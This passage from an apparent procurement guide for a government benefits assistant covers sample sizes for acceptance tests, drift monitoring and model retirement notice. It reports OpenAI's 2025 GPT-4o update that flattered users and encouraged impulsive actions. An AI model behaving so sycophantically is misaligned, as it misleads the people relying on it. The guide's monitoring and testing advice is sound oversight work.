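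Many people would read "95% accuracy on 500 questions" as "at least 475 correct", which allows 25 errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of passing is the sum, for k from 0 to 25, of C(500, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(500 − k). A system that is right 94% of the time, which is below the required 95%, has a 20% chance of passing. A system that is right 96% of the time fails about 11% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing under this rule and two stricter ones.

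| True accuracy | At least 475 of 500 | At least 479 of 500 | At least 484 of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 94% | 20% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 55% | 24% | 3% |
| 96% | 89% | 65% | 22% |
| 97% | Over 99% | 95% | 67% |

The 484 rule protects the agency well, but a vendor whose system is right 96% of the time keeps its promise and still fails the test 78% of the time, and it would be right to object. Lowering the pass mark would move the risk back to the agency, whereas asking more questions helps the vendor without hurting the agency. With 2,000 questions, the equivalent pass mark is 1,917, and the same system passes about 66% of the time.

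To choose a rule, the parties agree on an accuracy that should nearly always pass, an accuracy that should nearly always fail, and how much risk each side will carry. Suppose they choose 97% and 94%, with a 5% risk each. The approximate number of questions is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 1.645 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) / (0.06 − 0.03)]²,

or about 500, and the matching pass mark is 479. If the vendor wants 96% to be good enough, the gap narrows from three points to two and the test needs about 1,270 questions. Marking then takes 127 hours instead of 50. A vendor that wants the narrower gap could reasonably pay for the difference.

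The two risks can differ. An example in Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* gives the producer a 5% risk at 1.5% defective and the consumer a 10% risk at 10% defective. The plan needs only 52 items, with up to two defects allowed, because the two quality levels are far apart. An agency would rarely want that plan for legal information, since a system that misinforms one claimant in ten would still pass almost 10% of the time.

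### Testing for rare, serious failures

For mistakes such as giving an appeal deadline that is too late, the agency may want to require a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of no failures in n questions is (1 − p)^n. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, a system that fails 1% of the time must have at most a 5% chance of passing. Solving 0.99^n ≤ 0.05 gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 299 questions. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 questions.

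If a system passes n tests with no failures, the results support a failure rate below about 3/n. A vendor that reports "no failures in 50 tests" has therefore ruled out only failure rates above about 6%. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces this approximation to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

Good vendors have a substantial chance of failing under the zero-failure rule. A system that gets one deadline in a thousand wrong has a tenth of the error rate set by the 1% limit, yet it has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 questions. If the parties allow one mistake, they need 473 questions for the same protection, and that system's chance of failing the test falls to 8%. The agency should offer this option if it can write enough questions.

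The confidence level can also reflect how bad a missed failure would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who judges deploying an unsafe system to be one hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need 915 clean tests at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. These numbers are larger than those from the zero-failure rule partly because a hundredfold difference in severity requires more than 95% confidence. In both calculations, a failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many tests, so no test marked by caseworkers will demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000.

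The agency can't derive an acceptable failure rate from statistics alone. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls the choice a normative decision, like aviation's threshold of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and argues for setting the rate publicly and in advance. If 2,000 claimants a month ask about appeal deadlines, a 1% failure rate means about 20 of them get the wrong deadline.

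### Related questions and repeated runs

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the agency writes 100 situations and asks about each in five ways. If the assistant misunderstands one situation, it will probably get several of its five questions wrong, so the fifth question adds less information than the first.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers within a group are no more alike than answers from different groups, and 1 if each group is entirely right or entirely wrong. With m questions in each group, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. For groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so 500 questions give about as much information as 500 / 2.2 = 227 independent ones. The lower bound for a score of 96% then falls from 94.6% to about 93.9%.

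The effect can be much larger in real tests. Miller analysed DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for questions that shared a passage. That makes the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two ways of choosing 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The correlation between results on problems from the same template was about 0.74. For coding tasks grouped by software project it was about 0.04, so a buyer cannot safely use a figure from another test. Qiu found that a pilot on 15 of the original questions could closely predict the increase in variation, although the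 textbook formula alone underestimated it by 13–21% because it does not account for how the test drew its problems.

The agency could estimate ρ from its practice set and enlarge the test accordingly. It would be simpler to use each situation only once in the held-out set. If the agency has to group questions, many small groups are better than a few large ones. With 400 texts, a correlation of 0.1 and a score of 90%, the margin is 4.3 points for groups of ten and 9.3 points for groups of 50, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

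Repeated runs of one question also form a group. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers, but if ρ is 0.7, they are equivalent to only about 137 independent answers. The statistical appendix to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as one unit. Counting the outputs separately in the paper's main measurement would have overstated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

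Running each question more than once is still worthwhile, because it averages out the randomness in the model's choice of words. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, two runs of each question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, so after a few runs the agency would do better to write new questions. Miller also advises against lowering the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary just to get a steadier score, because this changes the model's behaviour. Schedule 1 fixes the setting so that it can't be lowered.

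Repeated runs can also show whether claimants will get consistent answers, which an average score hides. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that one system may always fail the same tasks while another with the same accuracy fails different ones each time. Failures that stay the same are much easier for a vendor to repair. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and want NIST to treat repeated runs as a requirement. Schedule 3 requires ten correct answers in a row, which is stricter than it may seem. A question that the assistant gets right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing, and one that it gets right 99% of the time has a 90% chance.

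### The status of NIST's guidance

The Princeton comment responds to the draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark evaluations. According to the comment, the draft recognises that a score can vary because of the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of test items. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft in January 2026, invited comments until 31 March, and lists procurement decisions among the uses of good evaluation reports. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to that draft in July. It advises evaluators to use power analysis to calculate how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size.

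A contract that cites the draft still needs its own sample size, confidence level and formula. As with the AI RMF, the agency should attach a dated copy, partly because the document's number may change. A later NIST evaluation draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801.

### Subgroups, several limits and retests

A good overall score can hide a bad one for a particular group. Suppose 450 of the 500 questions are in English and 50 are in Spanish. The assistant gets 440 of the English questions right, or 98%, but only 40 of the Spanish ones, or 80%. Its total is still 480. Adding a Spanish pass mark to the same test would help only a little, because even a perfect score on 50 questions can't rule out an error rate of about 6%. The agency needs extra Spanish questions, which it should leave out of the overall score to avoid distorting it.

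Setting several limits mainly increases the risk to the vendor. An inadequate system must still pass the test for the limit it violates, so adding more limits does not make it more likely to pass overall. But a good system can fail any of the tests by bad luck. With seven independent limits and a 5% vendor's risk on each, it would fail at least one about 30% of the time (1 − 0.95^7). The parties can reduce this risk by using larger samples or by dropping limits that neither side would enforce.

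Retests shift the risk to the agency. Under the "475 of 500" rule, a system with a true accuracy of 94% has a 20% chance of passing one test, but a 49% chance of passing at least one of three tests with new questions. Vendors often repair the system between tests, but the agency can't tell from a second score alone whether the repair worked or the vendor was luckier with the questions.

The contract can divide the buyer's risk among the permitted attempts. If the agency accepts a 5% risk overall and allows two tests, each test gets 2.5%, so its bounds need 97.5% confidence. This method, called a Bonferroni correction, remains valid even if the results are related. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using it to test 20 candidate thresholds for deciding when a model should answer. The contract should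 also fix the number of questions in advance, because a party that can stop the test when the score looks favourable in effect gets extra attempts.

### The benefits assistant's thresholds

These limits could fill the blanks in Schedule 3. They assume two permitted attempts and no repeated situations within a test set.

| Measure | Limit | Test set | Result needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
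| Serious Error Rate, all questions | No more than 3% | 500 general questions | 7 or fewer |
| Serious Error Rate, Spanish | No more than 5% | 250 further questions in Spanish | 5 or fewer |
| Appeal deadlines later than the real one | No more than 1% | 560 further deadline questions | 1 or none |
| Eligible test claimants turned away | No more than 2% | 280 further test claimants | 1 or none |
| Answers that rely on a repealed rule | No more than 2% | The 500 general questions | 3 or fewer |
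| In-scope questions refused | No more than 5% | The 500 general questions | 25 or fewer |
| Panel members who choose the right next step | At least 80% | 100 people, each reading a different answer | 89 or more |
| Agreed questions answered correctly all ten times | At least 95% | 100 agreed questions, ten runs each | 95 or more |

The general questions are all within the assistant's task, and the agency draws them in proportion to how often claimants ask about each topic. The 3% limit is illustrative. If the agency knows that its telephone staff make serious errors on 2% of calls, it should probably choose a lower limit.

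For most of the measures, a system exactly at the limit has less than a 2.5% chance of passing on each attempt. The refusal limit is more generous, because a claimant whose question is refused can telephone. A system that refuses exactly 5% of questions passes 55% of the time. The agreed questions also use a simple count, because they are a fixed list that the vendor has seen. The result describes performance on that list and needs no allowance for the choice of questions.

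A vendor needs to do considerably better than the limits to be confident of passing. Suppose its assistant makes serious errors on 0.6% of questions in each language, gives too late a deadline on 0.05%, turns away 0.1% of eligible people and relies on repealed rules in 0.2% of answers. Suppose too that it refuses 3% of questions, 95% of the panel understand it, and it gets 98% of the agreed questions right all ten times. The vendor then has at most about a 13% chance of failing at least one measure, and under a 2% chance of failing both attempts. If the assistant's deadline error rate were 0.1% instead, the chance of failing the deadline measure alone would be about 11%.

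The assistant fails if it makes two deadline errors, so a single marking mistake can decide the result. The third caseworker should therefore check every answer that either of the first two marks as a fail, as well as any they disagree on.

Paragraph 7 of the schedule already provides for a repair, a retest with new questions and rejection. The parties can set its limit at two failed tests and add:

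> Before the second test, the Vendor shall tell the Agency in writing what it changed. The Agency shall apply every limit again.

The vendor has to meet every limit again because a repair can cause new errors. If the vendor rewrites the standing instructions to stop the assistant giving late deadlines, the assistant may start refusing ordinary questions about earnings.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI grader. To show with 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 90% of wrong answers, the agency can test it on 61 wrong answers and allow it to miss no more than two. If a random sample contains too few wrong answers, caseworkers can collect more from earlier versions of the assistant. To show that the grader wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of right answers, they can test it on 340 right answers and allow it to reject no more than ten.

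Each attempt uses 1,590 held-out questions. Marking them takes two caseworkers about 160 hours in total, not counting the panel and the repeated runs, and the agency needs a second set of questions in reserve. A large agency may find this worthwhile. A smaller one could accept a 2% limit on late deadlines, which halves the number of deadline questions to 280, or remove deadlines from the assistant's task and send claimants to a page its caseworkers have written.

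## Monitoring for changes in output

An AI assistant that passes its acceptance test in June may answer the same questions differently in September. This is an example of output drift, a change over time in what a system produces for comparable inputs or in how well its outputs fit the task. The fit can worsen even when the answers stay the same, for example if the legislature shortens an appeal period and the assistant keeps giving the old deadline.

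### Five causes and who can see them

The vendor and the agency can see different causes of drift. A duty to detect a change works only if the party that owes it can notice the change.

| Cause | Who can see it | Suitable duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new or compressed model behind the same name | The upstream provider. The vendor and the agency see only different answers | The vendor reruns fixed questions, asks the provider about any change it detects and passes on the reply |
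| Altered instructions or filters | The vendor, for its own; the provider, for those built into its service | The vendor logs every edit and reruns the questions before releasing it |
| A fault in the serving system, meaning the machines and software that run the model | The provider, though it may take weeks to notice | The vendor tests the live service at varied times and forwards the provider's incident notices |
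| Changed retrieval data | The agency knows when a rule changes. The vendor can see whether the search step has the new page | The agency sends the page before the rule takes effect, and the vendor loads and tests it by that date |
| Changed users or inputs | The vendor sees the questions. Only the agency knows that it has sent out a confusing letter or added a link from its housing pages | The agency warns the vendor, and the vendor reports the mix of topics and languages each month |

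Some consequences of a change in output are visible only to the agency, such as a rise in late appeals or callers who quote the assistant's mistakes. The agency should report these to the vendor, which otherwise has no way of learning about them.

A system's accuracy can fall when its users change, even if the system stays the same. Suppose the assistant is right 98% of the time in English and 90% in Spanish. If the Spanish share of questions rises from 10% to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 97.2% to 94.8%. The vendor could fairly say that its product has not changed, but more claimants are getting wrong answers.

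### What a change of version can do

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compared how the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, answered the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but the dispute over its scoring is still useful to anyone writing a monitoring test.

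In the first version of Chen and colleagues' study, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. GPT-4's score on those numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March model called almost every number prime and the June model called almost every number composite, so neither could tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their test, but drew them at random. Many were divisible by 2 or 5 and easy to recognise, which probably explains why the March model still scored 84%. The measured fall was 95 points, 33 points or close to nothing, depending on the numbers in the test.

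The format of GPT-4's programming answers also changed between March and June. In March, 52% of its answers to 50 exercises ran as delivered, but only 10% did in June, because the later model put formatting marks around the code despite an instruction to give code alone. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June answers passed, against 52% in March. The model had become better at programming, but software that expected the old format would have broken. The same could happen to the benefits assistant if the vendor's software looks for the deadline in a fixed place in the model's reply, so monitoring has to test the answer that the claimant sees.

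An average can also hide new mistakes. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of that change may be randomness. Chen and colleagues measured randomness on an opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas 27% of answers changed between versions. A buyer also needs to run the same version twice, because it cannot interpret "12% of answers changed" without knowing how many change when the system stays the same.

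OpenAI had labelled both versions by date, so this study is evidence of what a version change can do and not of silent changes.

### Three incidents that testing missed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's standard evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release, which finished on 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. On 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

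A sycophantic benefits assistant might agree with a claimant who has the deadline wrong and writes, "I have 40 days to appeal, right?" The agency should include mistaken questions like this one in its monitoring. The agency also should not rely on users' ratings, since the people who liked OpenAI's update were approving of behaviour that OpenAI later withdrew.

Serving faults can be harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and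 the company's privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Willison (2025) recorded Anthropic's status notice about this fault on 9 September, about five weeks after the fault began. Anthropic's running notice on the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), added another affected model on 12 September.

A weekly run of 400 questions would probably have missed the fault at first, since only about three of them would have gone to the wrong servers. A user's later requests also tended to go to the same server, so a test from a single session could have missed the fault or greatly overstated it. The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A vendor should therefore test through the platform its customers use, at different times and in separate sessions. It also needs to forward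 the provider's incident notices, because its own tests may never detect a small intermittent fault.

The third incident occurred in the software around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool in March and April 2026 to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April.
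- On 26 March it released an update with a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it removed on 20 April.

The last change had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. Developers who called the models directly were unaffected. Like the team behind the coding tool, the vendor of the benefits assistant can change its own instructions without the change showing up in a version identifier.

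### Detecting changes that nobody has announced

A provider can save money by running a compressed copy of a model, which stores its weights (the numbers that define the model) less precisely. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) looked for changes of this kind in 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the models' weights, so the researchers could run the originals themselves and compare their output with what customers were getting.

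Researchers compared 31 AI services with the original models by sending the same prompts to both, collecting about ten answers to each prompt, and counting how many characters matched, position by position. If answers from the service and the original resembled each other less than answers from the same source did, the two probably differed. In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It flagged 11 of the 31 real services, and each audit cost less than $1. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that would alter the output.

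A flagged service may still be accurate enough for the buyer. Gao and colleagues found that differences in text were only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming tasks. The test also has more serious limits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that, for smaller models, it usually caught compression less than 20% of the time, and that different serving software could make two copies of the same model look different. A flag is therefore a good reason to question the provider, but it doesn't prove a breach.

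Much cheaper tests can now run every hour. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for each candidate, and some services disclose the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services each hour for more than four months and tracked those probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, at seven of ten providers. All but three involved models with published weights, and none were in the 19 services from OpenAI. The researchers had asked providers about earlier suspected changes, but two would not share details and two others did not reply.

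The method costs about 14 cents a year at the GPT-4.1 prices the researchers used, but only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway disclosed the probabilities it requires. It also does not show whether a change came from a new model or new hardware.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that does not require the provider to disclose the model's output probabilities. They looked for short prompts that the model answers sometimes with one first word and sometimes with another, even at its least random setting. A slight change to the model makes one of the two words stop appearing. They monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in a provider's public changelog about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks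 would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

A provider could defeat such tests by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit whose queries are hard to distinguish from ordinary use. But the audit needs a trusted copy of the model, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, so it does not suit a vendor that rents a closed model. Vendors of agents can also monitor actions. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses, which would matter if the benefits assistant could file appeals as well as explain them.

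These methods suit the vendor because the agency cannot access the rented model directly. A vendor could run one every hour and, if it detected a change, rerun the agency's questions that day.

### What NIST found about monitoring practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) draws on three practitioner workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants reported a lack of trusted monitoring standards and reliable reference answers. They also wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and some did not know what should happen after monitoring detects an anomaly. How often to monitor and who should do it remain open questions.

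The report records what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how common each difficulty is. The parties therefore have to agree on the baseline, threshold, timetable and response themselves.

### Setting up the tests

The agency needs both a regression suite and the weekly samples of live conversations in the MEASURE 2.4 clause, because each can find problems that the other misses. A regression suite is a fixed set of questions that the vendor asks the assistant repeatedly. It shows whether the assistant has changed, but not whether claimants have started asking about something new. The weekly samples do show this, but their scores also change with the mix of questions, even if the assistant stays the same.

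The agency could build a suite of 400 questions from those it used in acceptance testing, adding questions about deadlines, questions in Spanish and questions a mistaken claimant might ask. Because the vendor will know these questions, the agency should keep another 50 secret and type them into its public website each quarter, as a claimant would.

To reduce the effect of chance on the baseline, the vendor can ask each question three times and pass it if at least two answers are right. It must use the same method each week, because comparing this baseline with single answers would make the assistant appear to get worse even if nothing had changed. The method hides some unreliability, since a question that the assistant gets wrong one time in five fails only about one time in ten.

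The vendor should keep the full baseline answers as well as the marks. If the parties later change the AI grader, they can mark the old answers again so that they don't mistake a stricter grader for a worse assistant. When a rule changes, the agency should correct the affected answers in the marking guide, and the vendor should record a new baseline for those questions.

### How large a fall the tests can detect

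Suppose the assistant's true accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, and the agency tests it with 400 different questions each time. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 400),

or about 1.7 percentage points. At the 5% significance level, the two scores must differ by about 3.4 points before the agency can rule out chance. A real fall of three points produces a difference that large only about 40% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the agency would need about 1,060 questions in each test.

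Rerunning the same questions helps, because the agency can ignore those whose result did not change. Suppose the assistant passed 380 of the 400 questions at the baseline. This week it fails 20 of those and passes 8 that it failed before, for a total of 368, or 92%. If the assistant itself had not changed, each of the 28 changed results would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, would then be 3.6%, so the fall is significant at the 5% level. Treating the two totals as separate samples would give 8.5%, which is not significant.

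This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The parties can turn it into a table that needs no statistician:

| Questions whose result changed | Newly failed questions needed to signal a fall |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 40 | 27 |

Rerunning the questions would still catch a three-point fall only a little over half the time if about 28 results changed. It would catch the fall more often if fewer answers changed by chance, which is another reason to ask each question three times.

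Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each of 52 weekly tests has a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. If only falls count as changes, the chance is about 73%. If an agency demands a full investigation after every alarm, the vendor is likely to start treating alarms as a formality.

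A stricter weekly limit would reduce false alarms but could miss a noticeable decline in the assistant. Dividing the 5% among 52 tests gives about 0.1% for each, so 23 of the 28 changed results would have to be new failures to raise the alarm. It is better to repeat the test within two working days and raise the alarm only if both runs signal a fall. If the runs were independent, the yearly chance of a false alarm would be about 3%. The true figure is higher because both runs use the same baseline, but the second run still provides a check and costs the agency very little. Chauvin and colleagues used a far stricter rule when they tracked probabilities hourly. They reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum.

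The vendor should investigate any question that the assistant starts getting wrong consistently, even if the change in the average is not statistically significant. If the assistant gets a deadline question wrong 1% of the time, the chance that it does so three times in a row is one in a million. If it got the question right all three times at the baseline and wrong all three times this week, something has almost certainly changed.

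The MEASURE 2.4 clause requires an investigation when caseworkers mark more than eight of the 100 answers in a weekly live sample wrong. If the true error rate is 3%, chance alone triggers an investigation in about 0.3% of weeks. But if the rate doubles to 6%, the rule detects the change in only 15% of weeks. Combining four weeks of samples and investigating when more than 20 of the 400 answers are wrong gives a false alarm about 1% of the time and detects the doubled rate about three-quarters of the time.

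### Tracing an alarm to its cause

If the live score has fallen but the suite score has not, the likely cause is a change in users or a rule change that the suite does not cover. If both have fallen, the vendor can narrow down the cause by resending the instructions and rulebook passages stored with the baseline to the rented model. If the answers are now worse, the model or its serving system has probably changed. Otherwise, the vendor compares the passages its search step retrieves today with the stored ones, then checks its own instructions and filters.

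The vendor may be unable to find out more when the cause lies with the provider, as the researchers discovered when they asked providers about suspected changes. It can promise to ask the provider in writing and pass on the reply, but not to obtain an explanation. The provider may also need time to find the cause. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the bug that discarded its coding tool's reasoning. The contract should therefore set a short deadline for protecting claimants and a longer one for explaining what happened, since a vendor can switch off answers about claimants' deadlines before it knows why they are wrong.

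A changed answer may be a better one, as vendors point out and the 2023 programming results showed, so an alarm should start an investigation without counting as a breach. An alarm also makes it harder for the vendor to claim that it had not noticed a problem, which is useful under a notice term like GSA's.

### Logs, privacy and cost

Claimants tell the assistant about illness, debt and violence at home, and removing a name may not hide who wrote the message. Rao and colleagues list this conflict between privacy and monitoring among the barriers that practitioners face. Anthropic's 2025 incident shows that strict access controls can slow a repair. The regression suite avoids most of the problem because its questions describe invented claimants, so the vendor can keep those transcripts for years and share them with the provider. Live conversations need a short retention period, a list of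 people who may read them and a record of each access.

The suite is cheap to run. Asking 400 questions three times a week produces 62,400 answers a year. If each answer uses 3,000 tokens of instructions and passages and 300 tokens of output, the total would be about $790 at the prices in the 2025 tracking study ($3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens). Staff time costs much more. Caseworkers need ten hours a week to mark live samples and about four more to check 28 changed questions with three answers each. An AI grader that has passed the check in Schedule 3 can do the initial marking of the suite. It can also mark the deadline questions, because caseworkers already mark 100 live answers about deadlines each week.

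The vendor can reasonably pay for running the suite, and the agency for its own markers. Who pays for an investigation should depend on what caused the change. A vendor that had to pay when the agency forgot to send a new rule would charge every customer more to cover that risk. It would also have less reason to choose a reliable provider if the agency had to pay for upstream faults.

### A monitoring schedule for the benefits assistant

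This could be Schedule 5 of the agency's contract. It adds to the MEASURE 2.4 clause, which already covers the weekly live samples.

> 1. Suite. The Agency shall choose 400 questions (the "Suite") and may replace up to 40 each quarter. The Vendor shall not write instructions or filters for particular Suite questions.
>
> 2. Baseline. Within ten working days of acceptance, the Vendor shall ask the live Assistant each question three times, in separate sessions at least four hours apart. A question passes if at least two answers are right under Schedule 2. The Vendor shall keep the answers, retrieved passages, instructions and model version identifier. It shall record a new baseline for any question that the Agency replaces or whose correct answer changes.
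>
> 3. Weekly test. The Vendor shall repeat the Suite each week by the same method and send the Agency the answers and marks within one working day. The Agency shall check every question whose result has changed. If an exact two-sided McNemar test shows a fall at the 5% level, the Vendor shall repeat the Suite within two working days.
>
> 4. Alarm. An alarm occurs if:
> (a) the weekly test and its repeat both show a fall;
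> (b) the Assistant gives too late a deadline all three times for a question that it answered correctly all three times in the baseline; or
> (c) the Agency marks more than 20 answers wrong in four consecutive weekly samples of 100 general conversations. The Agency shall make this count every four weeks.
>
> 5. Response. Within four hours of notice of an alarm under paragraph 4(b), the Vendor shall replace the Assistant's answers on that topic with the Agency's telephone number until the question passes again. Within one working day of any alarm, it shall list all changes it has made since the last normal result and send the Upstream Provider written questions. Within ten working days, it shall report the cause with supporting records, or state what it has ruled out and when it will report again.
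>
> 6. Information. The Vendor shall forward any notice of a fault in the model or its serving system within one working day of receiving it. The Agency shall send new rules at least five working days before they take effect, or as soon as it has them, and shall tell the Vendor before it links to the Assistant from new pages.
>
> 7. Logs. The Vendor shall delete live conversations after 90 days, except those it needs for an open investigation. Only staff whom both parties have named may read them, and the Vendor shall record each access. The Vendor shall remove names, claim numbers and other identifying details before sending the Agency a sample. It shall not use live conversations to train a model, or send them to the Upstream Provider for an investigation without the Agency's written consent.
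>
> 8. Costs. The Vendor shall pay to run the Suite, and the Agency shall pay its own markers. The Vendor shall pay for an investigation unless its records show that the Agency's data, or the Agency's failure to give notice under paragraph 6, caused the alarm. In that case the Agency shall pay the hourly rate in the order form, up to 40 hours.
>
> 9. Effect. An alarm is not a breach. Missing a deadline in this Schedule is a breach, and the remedies in Clause 20 apply.

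A smaller agency could run the suite monthly and cut the staff time for checking by about three-quarters, but the suite might then take a month to detect a fault.

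## Managing model updates and retirements

Providers announce many changes in advance, which gives the agency a chance to test a new model before claimants use it. The most disruptive of these changes is retirement, when the provider deprecates a model (announces its withdrawal) and the vendor has to move the assistant to a successor before the old model shuts down.

### Version pinning

Version pinning is a right to keep using one fixed model version for a stated period. To honour it, the vendor of the benefits assistant would send every question to the version in Schedule 1 and avoid aliases such as "latest", which a provider can redirect to a newer model. Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* told developers that Google would redirect one such alias on 6 March 2026. Google promises two weeks' email notice of these switches only for breaking changes, according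 to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. A new model that gives different appeal deadlines may not count as a breaking change, because the vendor's software would still run.

One customer responded to Google's March notice by saying that an older model, also due to retire, was the only one that did a particular task reliably. That is weak evidence about the models, but it explains why buyers want to pin model versions, because a model that is better on average can be worse at a particular task.

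Pinning has drawbacks for both sides. The vendor has to maintain an old configuration for one customer after moving the others. The agency misses improvements, including better resistance to attacks. If a newly published attack works on the pinned model and the provider has fixed the weakness only in the successor, the vendor can add a filter, but it may not stop every version of the attack. The agency should therefore be able to end the pin early.

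A version pin also ends when the provider retires the model, even if the vendor promised to keep it longer. Before agreeing to a two-year pin, both parties should check how long the provider plans to keep that version available.

### Notice periods at three providers

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company notified developers about Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, 61 days later. Notice used to be longer, and Claude 2 had 181 days in 2025. Every retirement date Anthropic has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice, so a vendor should plan for the minimum.

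OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 got the full six months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and a user on OpenAI's community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". A vendor that depends on six months' notice should ask OpenAI to include it in the contract between them.

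Google's notice has varied much more. It gave users of its Gemini API, which lets software send requests to Google's models, 103 days' notice before shutting down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026. On 8 October it announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released only 56 days earlier, were already going to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google said on 18 September that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated". On 2 November it gave 29 days' notice that it would redirect requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. On 1 December it gave 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, which was released on 13 October.

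| Provider | Stated minimum notice | Recent examples | After the date |
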